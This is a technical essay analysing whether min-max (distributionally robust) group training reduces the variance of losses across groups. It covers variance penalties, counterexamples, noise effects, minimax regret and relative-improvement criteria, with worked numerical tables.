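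In the short conference version of the paper, Namkoong and Duchi prove that the formula is exact with high probability once n is at least M² times the largest of 24ρ/σ², 16/σ² and 1, where σ² is the population variance. With M = 1, ρ = 5 and σ = 0.2, this requires 3,000 examples. Because training compares many models, Duchi and Namkoong also prove that the formula holds simultaneously for all models whose variance is above a threshold. This result does not cover models with very low variance, which the penalty favours most, but the limit on the error still applies to them.

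Some papers that use the theorem do state this condition. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018), which is about choosing a limited set of items when each further item adds less value, states that the equivalence is exact only if the sample variance is high enough.

The ban on negative weights also prevents a kind of levelling down. Suppose one model has losses of 0 and 0.4 on two examples, and another has 0.45 on both. With ρ = 2, the mean plus the variance penalty is 0.483 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, so minimizing this sum would favor the second model, which is worse on both examples. The robust losses are 0.4 and 0.45, so robust training favors the first. More generally, a model with a lower loss on every example always has a lower robust loss, because every average of its losses with nonnegative weights is lower.

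### Why the penalty fades with more data

For a fixed ρ, the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is appropriate because the mean is more reliable in a larger sample. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, under standard smoothness conditions and with a single best model, robust training converges to the model with the lowest expected loss. With enough data, it therefore gives the same result as average-loss training.

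It would behave strangely as a fairness method. In the earlier two-group example, the model outputs one probability q, and average-loss training gives q = 0.75 and a gap of 0.549 between the groups. If the training examples match the population shares exactly and ρ = 5, the mean plus the penalty is lowest at q = 0.75 − 0.433√(2ρ/n).

| Training examples | q | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
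| 100 | 0.613 | 0.230 |
| 10,000 | 0.736 | 0.513 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.749 | 0.546 |

The gap more than doubles as the data grow, although the two groups have not changed. A developer could prevent this by raising ρ along with n, but then the penalty would no longer be a correction for sampling error.

Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee concerns expected loss alone. With high probability, the expected loss of the robust model is at most the lowest value, over all allowed models, of

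expected loss + 2√(2ρ × variance / n),

plus a term proportional to ρ/n. A higher ρ makes the guarantee more certain but also looser. It is most useful when some model has both a low expected loss and a low variance.

Duchi and Namkoong's clearest example is estimating a median. The data equal −1 or 1 with equal probability, and 0 with a small probability δ. The best guess is 0, and they define the loss so that this guess has zero loss on every example, and hence no variance. Average-loss training returns the median of the sample, which is 1 if more than half of the observations are 1, and −1 if more than half are −1. With a million examples and δ = 0.001, its expected loss is at least 0.001 above the optimum with a probability of at least 0.31. Robust training is almost certain to be within about 0.0006 of the optimum. However, the proven advantage only appears above roughly 330,000 examples,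 and Duchi and Namkoong call the median problem contrived. They also note that robust training cannot beat average-loss training in general. With large samples it often has a slightly higher expected loss, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### Rare and common classes

The experiments on real data are more relevant to the fairness question because they report errors separately for rare and common classes. In the first, the model predicts whether the HIV-1 virus will cut a protein fragment at its centre. The virus cuts 1,360 of the 6,590 fragments in the data set. Duchi and Namkoong trained on a random nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this 50 times. The training loss was the logistic loss, the cross-entropy for two classes. The table gives average test results.

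| ρ | Mean logistic loss | Error, all fragments | Error, cut (rare) | Error, not cut (common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average-loss training) | 0.171 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% |
| 100 | 0.176 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.194 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% |
| 10,000 | 0.303 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% |

From the first row to the last, the gap between the two error rates falls from 15.6 to 11.3 percentage points. Nearly all of this comes from the rare class, whose error rate falls by 4.1 points. The common class's error rate rises by 0.15 points, which Duchi and Namkoong describe as insignificant. They attribute the pattern to variance. Average-loss training does badly on the rare class, so examples from that class have losses far above the mean and add a lot of variance. Robust training gives these examples more weight.

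The second experiment used the Reuters corpus of 804,414 news articles, with a separate classifier for each of four overlapping topics. The rarest topic, Economics, covers about 15% of the articles. Each run trained on a tenth of the articles and tested on the rest. With average-loss training, the Economics classifier found 67.6% of the economics articles. With ρ = 100,000 it found 76.8%, while the share of its positive predictions that were correct fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. The classifiers for the other three topics also found 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points more of their articles. At ρ = 1,000,000 the Economics classifier found 79.7%, but only 74.8% of its positive predictions were correct.

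These are real gains for rare classes, but they are weak evidence for the variance formula. The formula concerns the loss, and the mean logistic loss rose in both experiments even as the classifications improved. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain this. The robust models may have been right more often but less confident. In the HIV experiment with ρ = 10,000, the error on the training data was only 2.4%, yet the mean training loss was 0.283, which is what a model would get by giving every correct label a probability of about 0.75. Lower confidence on easy examples would raise their losses towards those of the hard ones, and so reduce the variance without changing many predictions. The paper doesn't report the variance of the losses, so we can't confirm this.

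The values of ρ are also very large, and the highest exceeds the number of training examples for each HIV model (about 5,900). At the highest ρ, the formula is exact only if the lowest loss is no more than 0.54 standard deviations below the mean. This can happen when most losses are close to zero and a few are very high, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The training also weighted individual examples rather than whole classes, and the penalty covers differences within a class as well as between classes. Duchi and Namkoong compared their method with several standard ways of restricting the model's parameters, but not with giving the rare class more weight, so it's unclear how much of the gain requires a variance penalty. Still, the later reading of the theorem is understandable, because their summary describes ρ as a setting for trading absolute performance against variance, which they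 explain as "uniform or across-the-board performance".

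## What the theorem says when the units are groups

The variance claim applies Duchi and Namkoong's theorem to groups instead of single examples, which changes three things. The formula uses the average losses of k groups instead of the losses of n examples. The worst case is taken over the whole simplex of weights instead of a small ball around equal weights. The goal is similar treatment of the groups, whereas the theorem is about expected loss on new data. Results below without a named source are elementary and derived here.

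*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (2022) treats the worst case over groups and the worst case over examples as separate problems. It describes the chi-squared ball over examples, which needs no group labels, as closely linked to variance regularisation.

### Variance across examples and between groups

When groups are the units, all the examples in a group must share one weight. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, derive two familiar worst cases from one formula, one without this restriction and one with it. If an adversary can choose any n training examples, the worst case is the mean loss of the n hardest ones, known as the conditional value-at-risk. If the adversary can only choose whole groups of n examples, the worst case is the largest group loss, so differences within a group no longer matter.

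The law of total variance shows how much this leaves out. Suppose group i has a share pᵢ of the data, an average loss Lᵢ and a variance vᵢ among its own examples, and L̄ is the overall mean. Then

variance across examples = [p₁(L₁ − L̄)² + … + pₖ(Lₖ − L̄)²] + [p₁v₁ + … + pₖvₖ].

The first bracket is the variance between groups, and the second is the average variance within them. In the running example at q = 3/4, the loss is 0.288 for people with label 1 and 1.386 for people with label 0. The total variance is 0.226, but only a third of it, 0.075, is between the groups. The rest is within group 2, which contains both labels.

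One model can therefore have a lower variance across examples than another but a higher variance between groups. The table compares two invented models on two groups of equal size. Under the first, half of each group has a loss of 0 and the other half has a loss of 1. Under the second, everyone in a group has the same loss.

| Model | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss | Variance across examples | Within groups | Between groups |
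|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven within groups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Uneven between groups | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Both models have a mean loss of 0.5, so a penalty on the variance across examples favours the second, even though it has a gap of 0.4 and the first has no gap.

Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, call the between-group part the coarse loss variance. In their example, people differ in colour, height and whether they wear a hat, and only colour and height are sensitive attributes. The losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, and people with hats have twice the average loss, but the coarse loss variance is zero.

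Lowering the variance across examples still limits the differences between groups. Khani and colleagues prove that a group's loss differs from the overall mean by at most the standard deviation across examples divided by the square root of the group's share of the population. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the loss of a group that makes up half the population can differ from the mean by at most 0.28. For a group that makes up 4%, the limit is 1.0, which has no effect if losses lie between 0 and 1. The limit is loosest for small groups, which are usually the ones min-max training is meant to help.

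*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and Grgic-Hlaca, 2018) uses inequality indices from economics to measure how unequally an algorithm benefits people, and splits the total into a part between groups and a part within them. It shows that minimising only the between-group part can raise both the within-group part and the total. So even if a penalty reduces the variance between groups, it wouldn't guarantee that individuals get more similar results.

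### The size of the worst case

From here on, unless stated otherwise, all groups count equally, whatever their size, so the mean is the plain average of the k group losses and s is their standard deviation. The other common measure of spread is the gap between the highest and lowest loss. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) proves that this gap is between √2 and √2 × k times the standard deviation, so one is zero exactly when the other is.

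The Cauchy–Schwarz proof works for k group losses as it does for n example losses. With a ball of size ρ, the robust loss is the mean plus s√(2ρ/k), as long as no weight becomes negative. The weights are guaranteed to stay nonnegative for every set of losses only if ρ is at most k/(2(k − 1)). But the ball covers the whole simplex only if ρ is at least k(k − 1)/2, which is (k − 1)² times as large. The two limits are equal for two groups, but for ten groups they are 0.56 and 45.

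With three groups, one can draw this. The simplex is a triangle with equal weights at its centre. The largest circle that fits inside the triangle is the largest ball with no negative weights, and the circle through the corners has twice its radius. The worst case over the triangle must be at least the worst case over the inner circle and at most the worst case over the outer one. For k groups, the same argument gives

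mean + s/√(k − 1) ≤ largest group loss ≤ mean + s√(k − 1).

The largest loss reaches the upper bound when one group has a high loss and all the others have the same lower loss. It reaches the lower bound when all but one of the groups tie at the maximum.

With ten groups, the multiple of s can therefore be anything from 1/3 to 3. The table shows a set of group losses at each extreme.

| Ten group losses | Mean | Largest | Standard deviation |
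|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.500, nine at 0.444 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.017 |
| Nine at 0.500, one at 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.150 |

Average-loss training and min-max training both rank these two models equally, although the second has nine times the spread of the first.

The closest published result is in *Risk Variance Penalization* by Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020). They study domains, such as different research centres, and place the largest domain loss between the mean plus a smaller multiple of s and the mean plus a larger one. If their distances are measured on a single scale, the larger multiple is √(k − 1). The smaller one depends on how far the lowest loss is below the mean, so it varies between models. For any one model, some multiple between the two makes the formula exact, and Xie and colleagues infer that changing the set of allowed weights is equivalent to changing the strength of a penalty.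 That is true for a single model, but training compares models, and a penalty on s reliably reproduces the min-max ranking only if the same multiple applies to all of them.

Unlike the penalty in the original theorem, the multiple doesn't shrink as the data grow. The bounds depend only on the number of groups.

If the groups are themselves a random sample, a statistical reading is still possible. Xie and colleagues show that the mean plus 1.96 × s/√k is then an approximate upper confidence limit for the expected loss over all domains. With three training domains, they set the multiple of s to 1.96/√3, or about 1.13, although the approximation assumes far more than three domains. This reading may suit meta-learning, where the training tasks represent a larger population of tasks. It doesn't suit protected groups, because men and women are not a random sample from a larger population of groups.

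### Two groups

For k = 2, the upper and lower bounds coincide, so the largest loss is exactly the mean plus s, where s is half the gap. In the running example at q = 3/4, the mean of 0.562 plus s of 0.275 gives the worst-group loss of 0.837.

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, arrive at the same quantity by starting from a definition of fairness. They call a model perfectly fair if all subgroups have the same average loss, and propose minimising the mean plus λ times a measure of how much the subgroup losses deviate. They note that for two subgroups the standard deviation is half the gap. With this measure and λ = 1, their objective is therefore the min-max objective. For two equally weighted groups, the variance claim is almost literally true, except that the penalty is on the standard deviation instead of the variance and its strength is fixed.

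The mean plus λs is a weighted average of the two groups' losses, with weight (1 + λ)/2 on the higher loss and (1 − λ)/2 on the lower one. Both weights are positive until λ reaches 1. Above that, the better-off group's weight is negative, so raising its loss improves the objective. Min-max training corresponds to λ = 1, the strongest penalty for which raising that group's loss never improves the objective.

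The penalty implied by min-max training may be too weak in some applications. Xie and colleagues trained models to classify coloured images of handwritten digits, in which the colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. They used two training domains, in which the colour was misleading for 10% and 20% of the images, and tested on nine domains where this share ranged from 10% to 90%. Models trained with direct variance penalties used the shape and did well in the worst domain, but models trained with average-loss or min-max training did not. With two domains, min-max training is equivalent to their own penalty with λ = 1, so the λ that worked was presumably larger. They report the best accuracy that each method reached during training, which overstates the performance of all the methods.

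### The excess over the mean

For any number of groups, there is one measure of inequality that min-max training can't make worse. Call the largest group loss minus the mean group loss the excess. Let A be the model with the lowest mean group loss, and let M be a min-max model from the same set of allowed models. By definition,

- the largest loss of M is at most the largest loss of A;
- the mean loss of M is at least the mean loss of A.

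Subtracting each model's mean loss from its largest loss shows that the excess of M is at most the excess of A. The proof does not assume convexity, and it holds whichever min-max model M is. For two groups, the excess is half the gap between their losses, so min-max training cannot widen that gap.

The result assumes that both models are exact minimisers. If each training run only comes within ε of its best possible value, the excess can grow by up to 2ε and a two-group gap by up to 4ε. The result applies only to the losses that training minimises, so it guarantees nothing about new data.

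Equal group weights matter as well, because ordinary average-loss training weights groups by size. Suppose group 1 supplies 90% of the data, and one model has losses of 0.10 on group 1 and 0.30 on group 2, while another has losses of 0.29 and 0. Average-loss training selects the first model, because its weighted mean loss is 0.12, compared with 0.261 for the second. Min-max training selects the second, which increases the gap between the groups from 0.20 to 0.29.

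This reversal depends on having just two models to choose from. If the developer can choose between them at random, using the second with probability 0.41 gives both groups an expected loss of 0.178, which is lower than the largest group loss under either model. With convex losses and a convex set of models, the gap between two groups cannot grow, whatever their sizes. If a model made the other group strictly the worst off, moving part of the way back towards A would lower the largest loss, so that model could not have been the min-max model.

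### A counterexample with three groups

With three groups, the excess can fall while the spread rises. Suppose the allowed models are C and D.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean | Largest | Excess | Standard deviation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.197 | 0.31 | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.17 |

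Average-loss training picks D, and min-max training picks C. The largest loss falls by 0.01 and the excess falls too, as it must. But the standard deviation rises from 0.080 to 0.141, and the gap nearly doubles. The variance claim is therefore false as a general statement about groups.

This is because the min-max objective depends only on the largest loss. Moving from D to C improves the objective by 0.01, the drop in group 1's loss. Group 2's loss more than doubles and group 3's falls to zero, but neither change affects the objective because neither group ends up above 0.30. A variance penalty depends on every group's loss, and it falls when a group above the mean improves or a group below the mean gets worse.

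Supporters of min-max training needn't regard this as a defect. Martinez and colleagues describe judging a system only by its performance on the worst group as a design choice. That position on fairness is coherent, but it gives no reason to expect similar losses across groups.

Randomizing between the models doesn't remove the counterexample. If the developer uses C with probability t, group 1 has an expected loss of 0.31 − 0.01t. This remains the largest loss until t reaches 1, so the min-max solution is still C alone.

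The running example can't produce such a reversal, however many groups it has. When a model outputs a single probability q for everyone, a group's loss is −ln(1 − q) minus the group's share of 1s times ln(q/(1 − q)). The standard deviation of the losses is therefore the standard deviation of those shares times the absolute value of ln(q/(1 − q)). This shrinks as q approaches 1/2. Average-loss training sets q to the mean share. Min-max training sets q to the share nearest 1/2, or to 1/2 itself if the groups lie on both sides, so its q is never further from 1/2 than that of average-loss training. The variance claim is true for this family of models, and may well be true for others, because of the models and not because of the min-max objective.

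The bounds on the largest loss also limit how much the spread can grow. The standard deviation of M is at most √(k − 1) times its excess. That excess is at most the excess of A, which is at most √(k − 1) times the standard deviation of A. Min-max training can therefore multiply the standard deviation by at most k − 1. For two groups this factor is 1, which is the earlier result. For three groups it is 2, and moving from D to C multiplies the standard deviation by 1.76. With ten groups, suppose A has one loss of 0.501 and nine of 0.444, while M has nine of 0.500 and one of zero. Moving from A to M lowers the largest loss by 0.001 and raises the standard deviation from 0.017 to 0.150.

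If losses cannot be negative, the variance between groups is at most the excess times the mean, so a low mean loss also limits the variance. With a mean of 0.02 and an excess of 0.03, for example, the standard deviation is at most about 0.024, whatever the number of groups. Large reversals can occur only if the mean loss is high enough for some groups to be far below it.

### Negative weights

A penalty on the standard deviation with any fixed, positive strength would favour D, which has both the lower mean and the lower standard deviation. C's largest loss is its mean plus 0.71 standard deviations, and D's is its mean plus 1.41. These are the smallest and largest multiples the bounds allow for three groups, so the min-max objective in effect penalises C's standard deviation half as strongly as D's.

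If the ball can include negative weights, its worst case equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation for every set of group losses, so the same multiple applies to both models. Jung and colleagues build a fairness method, FairDRO, on this version of the formula, using a lemma they credit to Xie and colleagues. With a multiple of 1.41, the worst weights for C are 0.667, 0.667 and −0.333, which give a robust loss of 0.40. For D, the worst case puts all the weight on group 1 and gives a robust loss of 0.31, so this objective selects D.

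With negative weights, the objective can reward levelling down, as a plain variance penalty can. Raising group 3's loss under C from 0 to 0.05 would lower C's robust loss from 0.40 to 0.383. Jung and colleagues present negative weights as an advantage because they penalise the high-accuracy group more aggressively than ordinary reweighting can. Min-max training excludes negative weights, so it cannot reward this kind of harm, but it also cannot penalise the spread consistently.

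### An objective for which the claim is exact

There is a middle way, which keeps the weights non-negative and still penalises the variance exactly within a certain range. Mohri and colleagues proposed the objective in their original paper. Instead of confining the weights to a ball, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the groups' shares of the data, p₁, …, pₖ. Without their separate penalty on the model's complexity, the objective is to

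minimise, over models, the maximum over weightings of w₁L₁ + … + wₖLₖ − μ[(w₁ − p₁)²/p₁ + … + (wₖ − pₖ)²/pₖ].

The bracket is the chi-squared distance between the weights and the shares, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. At μ = 0 this is min-max training. As μ grows, the weights stay closer to the shares and the objective approaches average-loss training.

To find the maximum, write each weight as wᵢ = pᵢ(1 + tᵢ), so that tᵢ is the proportional change in group i's weight. Because the weights must sum to one, the changes average to zero when each counts in proportion to pᵢ. Let L̄ now be the mean loss weighted by the groups' shares. The expression to maximise becomes L̄ plus the sum, over all groups, of

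pᵢ[tᵢ(Lᵢ − L̄) − μtᵢ²].

Each bracket is largest at tᵢ = (Lᵢ − L̄)/(2μ), where it equals (Lᵢ − L̄)²/(4μ). These changes average to zero as required, because deviations from a weighted mean always do. The maximum is therefore

L̄ + V/(4μ),

where V is the variance between groups, the first bracket in the law of total variance. The formula is exact as long as no weight is negative, which means that the lowest group loss can be at most 2μ below the mean.

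Within this range, the variance claim holds for any number of groups and any group sizes. The selected model can't have a lower mean than the model from average-loss training, so it can be selected only if its variance is no higher. The table shows what happens to C and D as μ decreases, for three groups of equal size.

| μ | Objective for C | Objective for D | Selected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.205 | D |
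| 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.213 | D |
| 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.229 | D |
| 0.010 | 0.295 | 0.290 | D |
| 0.005 | 0.298 | 0.300 | C |
| 0 (min-max training) | 0.300 | 0.310 | C |

The formula is exact for C down to μ = 0.1 and for D down to μ = 0.028. Below these values, the groups with the lowest losses already have zero weight, so the objective rises more slowly than the formula predicts. At μ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.300 for C, but the true value is 0.275. The choice switches to C only when μ is below 0.0067. The claim therefore holds for a moderate penalty but fails as training approaches pure min-max, the case for which Collins and colleagues made it.

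Mohri and colleagues introduced the penalty because their bound on the loss for new data is looser for weightings far from the groups' shares. The penalty discourages such weightings, so any reduction in the variance between groups is a side effect of statistical caution, much as it was for Duchi and Namkoong. They then leave the penalty out to simplify their analysis of the training algorithm.

*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) uses a penalty of this type to control how far the group weights move. It subtracts λ times their Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, which is another measure of distance between weightings. The resulting maximum is a tilted average of the group losses, and for large λ it is approximately the mean plus s²/(2λ). For model C, the exact value is 0.2185 and the approximation is 0.22 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the exact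 value is 0.262 and the approximation is 0.30. Every group keeps a positive weight under this penalty, so the variance formula becomes inaccurate gradually instead of failing at a threshold.

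## Groups that are not equally hard to predict

Comparing groups by their losses assumes that the same loss means the same thing in every group, which is doubtful when some groups are harder to predict than others. Part of a group's loss may be irreducible, meaning no model could remove it with the inputs available. In the running example, a model can reach a loss of zero on group 1 but never less than 0.693 on group 2, because the input contains no information that distinguishes that group's 0s from its 1s.

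Noisy labels can make one group harder to predict than another, and so can missing features. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers groups whose records contain different tests. It proves that if two groups come from the same population and one has extra tests on record, that group's lowest achievable loss is no higher than the other's, provided the model can ignore the extra tests. If a blood test could reveal the label of everyone in group 2, a model given the result could reach zero loss on that group too. The 0.693 is therefore irreducible only for the recorded inputs.

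### How noise affects min-max training

With squared loss, the irreducible part separates exactly. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, write the loss as the sum of two terms:

mean squared distance from the true average label + variance of the label noise.

The true average label is the average label among people with the same input. A model affects only the first term, which measures how far its predictions are from this average. In a single population, the second term, which measures how much labels vary around the average, is constant, so minimising the loss also brings the model as close as possible to the true average. With several groups, each has its own constant, which helps determine which group has the largest loss.

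Suppose a model must output one number β for everyone. In a quiet group, the true value is always 0. In a noisy group, the true values have mean 1 and variance v. The expected squared error is β² for the quiet group and (1 − β)² + v for the noisy group.

| Noise variance v | Min-max β | Quiet group's loss | Noisy group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
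| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

As v rises from 0 to 1, the min-max model moves from halfway between the groups to the noisy group's own best value, even though neither group's true average changes. When v is 1 or more, all the weight is on the noisy group, but that group gains little. At v = 1.5, moving from β = 0.5 to β = 1 lowers the noisy group's loss from 1.75 to 1.50 and quadruples the quiet group's loss.

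A gap of 0.5 then remains. A developer could close it only by raising β to 1.25, where both groups have a loss of 1.56. This is an extreme case of levelling down, because it increases even the worse-off group's loss.

### Moving past the point of equal loss

The change at v = 1 is an instance of a general condition. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study a single linear model for two groups in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. They call the groups balanced if, under each group's best model, that group's loss is no higher than the other group's. This holds if the difference in noise variance is no larger than the extra loss the less noisy group would have under the other group's best model. In the example that extra loss is 1, so the groups are balanced up to v = 1.

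For balanced groups, the model with equal losses lies between the two groups' best models. Fallah and colleagues point out that moving towards this model reduces the gap, but moving past it can increase the gap again. At v = 0.5, equal weights give β = 0.5 and losses of 0.25 and 0.75, with the noisy group's loss higher. A weight of 3/4 on the noisy group gives β = 0.75 and equal losses. Putting all the weight on the noisy group gives β = 1 and losses of 1.00 and 0.50, so the gap is 0.50 again, but the noisy group now has the lower loss.

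Giving more weight to a disadvantaged group therefore does not always make the losses more equal. Min-max training stops adding weight once the losses are equal, because beyond that point the quiet group would have the largest loss. A developer who sets the weights by hand could go past that point.

The definition of fairness matters more when the groups are not balanced. Fallah and colleagues measure fairness by the gap between the groups' losses. They exclude a model from their frontier only if another model does at least as well on both losses and the gap, and better on at least one of the three. At v = 1.5, β = 1 gives both groups a lower loss than β = 1.25, but β = 1.25 is still on the frontier because no other model gives the groups equal losses.

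### Minimising the largest regret

Another approach is to minimise the largest regret instead of the largest loss, as Agarwal and Zhang (2022) propose in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any allowed model could achieve on that group. In the running example, those lowest losses are 0 and 0.693.

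| q | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss | Group 1 regret | Group 2 regret | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (min-max training) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 (average-loss training) | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.288 | 0.144 | 0.562 |
| 0.80 (minimax regret) | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.570 |

The choice between comparing losses and comparing regrets determines which model treats the groups alike and which group average-loss training neglects. Min-max training equalises the losses but leaves a gap of 0.693 between the regrets, and minimax regret does the reverse, with a gap of the same size. Average-loss training gives q = 0.75. Group 2 has the larger loss there, so min-max training lowers q, but group 1 has the larger regret, so minimax regret raises it. Minimax regret raises the average loss by only 0.008, compared with 0.131 for min-max training.

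Agarwal and Zhang use a similar example to show that min-max training is sensitive to noise. One source of data always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must guess either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is squared error. Min-max training picks 0.6, which lowers the noisy source's loss from 0.29 to 0.26 but raises the constant source's loss from 0.04 to 0.25. The largest regret is 0.21 for a guess of 0.6 and 0.03 for a guess of 0.3.

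Minimax regret is min-max training after subtracting a constant from each group's loss, so much of the earlier analysis carries over to regrets. With two equally weighted groups, minimising the largest regret cannot produce a wider gap in regret than average-loss training does, but with three or more groups, the spread of the regrets can still grow.

For two groups, convex losses and a convex set of models, minimising the largest regret makes the two regrets equal. If one group had the larger regret, moving the model slightly towards that group's own best model would reduce it, so the model could not have been the solution. Minimising the largest loss does not guarantee equal losses. In the example with v = 1.5, the solution is already the noisy group's best model, but that group still has the larger loss. The variance claim is therefore more reliable for regrets than for losses, although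 equal regrets may mean very unequal losses.

### Tests with added noise

Hastings and colleagues compared min-max training with minimax regret on artificial data designed to show the difference. They used 50 groups of 100 examples each. Half the groups followed the curve x² with a noise variance between 1 and 2, and the other half followed x² + 1 with a noise variance of at most 0.1. Min-max training moved towards the lower, noisier curve, while minimax regret settled halfway between the two. A model on the lower curve has a squared distance from the truth of 0 for the noisy groups and 1 for the others. A model halfway between the curves has a squared distance of 0.25 for every group.

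They also trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The four groups were defined by hair colour and gender. They replaced the labels of half the images in the two dark-haired groups, which are the larger ones, with random labels chosen by coin flip, so about a quarter of those groups' labels were wrong. The table shows how many percentage points each group's accuracy was below the best achievable.

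| Training | Dark-haired women | Dark-haired men | Blond women | Blond men | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 3.63 | 2.80 | 14.56 | 28.89 | 73.22% |
| Minimax regret | 3.63 | 4.01 | 6.77 | 10.00 | 73.89% |

Without the added noise, the largest shortfall was 10.00 points under both rules. With the noise, min-max training sacrificed the two small groups for the two large ones, which is what its users want to avoid. The average accuracies barely reveal the problem because they differ by less than a point. Hastings and colleagues added the noise themselves, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

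The improvement also took more computing time. To estimate each group's lowest achievable loss, the developer has to train a separate model for each group. On the original CelebA data, min-max training took 4 hours 49 minutes. Minimax regret took about 5 hours, plus nearly 7.5 hours for the four separate models.

Hastings and colleagues propose a method that avoids the separate models. A second network outputs a number f for each example and is trained to maximise the average of 2(y − h)f − f², where y is the label and h is the main model's prediction. This expression multiplies the label by f but never squares it, so noise that averages zero drops out. The best f is the difference between the true average label and the main model's prediction, and the maximum is the mean square of that difference. The main model is trained to minimise the largest of these maxima across the groups. The method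 took 7 hours 28 minutes in total, but on the original labels its largest shortfall was 15.28 points, for blond women, compared with 10.00.

### Where regret goes wrong

Minimax regret can also make the worse choice, as Agarwal and Zhang show with three models. The table sets their small margin at 0.01.

| Model | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss | Group 1 regret | Group 2 regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
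| First | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 |

Minimax regret picks the second model, which spares group 1 a 0.01 increase in loss but leaves group 2's loss 0.50 higher than under the third model. Min-max training picks the third model, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. Minimax regret has the same weakness as any rule that considers only the maximum.

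Neither rule picks the first model in the example, but group 1's regret is measured against that model's loss. Without it, group 1's lowest achievable loss would be 0.50, the third model's largest regret would be 0.01, and both rules would choose the third model. A developer can therefore change the result by adding a model that nobody would use. Agarwal and Zhang note that this can happen in practice when the best models for different groups vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

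### A cap on the score in Fair PCA

Unequal difficulty also matters when there are no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data with many features along a few directions, chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. A fair version could choose the direction that maximises the smallest variance captured for any group. Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025) reject this objective in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* because, with two groups, if one has far less variance along its best direction than the other, the smallest captured variance can't exceed that amount, however much the chosen direction captures for the other group.

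In an invented example, group A has a variance of 10 horizontally and 2 vertically, group B has 0.5 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the two directions are uncorrelated. The raw objective cannot score above 1, the most that any direction captures for B, so it picks the vertical direction, which captures 2 for A and 1 for B. Matakos and colleagues instead minimise the largest shortfall from a group's own best, which is a form of regret. Their rule picks a nearly horizontal direction that captures 9.53 for A and 0.53 for B, leaving each group 0.47 below its best. Compared with their rule, the raw objective captures 7.53 less for A and 0.47 more for B.

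Matakos and colleagues prove that the shortfalls are equal at the optimum when there are two groups. They state that the min-max form does not ensure parity with more than two groups, and their results for three age groups in COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants, were unequal.

### Relative improvement

Regret removes each group's minimum loss but still compares groups in absolute units. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, argue that this is misleading if one group has much more to gain from a good model than another. They measure the share of the possible gain that a group receives:

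relative improvement = (baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − lowest achievable loss).

The baseline is a simple prediction, such as the average outcome for everyone. A group scores 0 with the baseline, 1 with its own best model, and below 0 with any model that does worse than the baseline for that group. The rule selects the model whose lowest group score is highest.

Han and colleagues justify it with bargaining theory. The groups are players who must agree on one model, and they get the baseline if they fail to agree. The rule is then the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which dates from 1975. For two groups, it is the only rule that meets four axioms:

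- Pareto optimality: no other model is at least as good for both groups and better for one.
- Symmetry: swapping the groups' names changes nothing else.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one group's loss by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the relative improvements.
- Individual monotonicity: if more models become available and the other group's lowest achievable loss stays the same, a group does not end up worse off.

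With more than two groups, no rule can meet all four conditions. In that case, Han and colleagues use a lexicographic version, which meets a weaker form of monotonicity.

The axiom of scale invariance separates this rule from the others. Adding a constant to one group's loss can change the min-max model but not the minimax regret model, and multiplying one group's loss by a constant can change both. The axiom is natural in bargaining theory because the players' utilities have no common unit. It is less compelling here because a developer measures every group's loss on the same scale, and an error of a given size may well matter equally in each group.

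A more practical advantage is that, unlike minimax regret, this approach guarantees that no group ends up worse off than at the baseline, provided the baseline is itself an allowed model. The baseline scores 0 for every group, so the model with the highest minimum score cannot score below 0 for any group.

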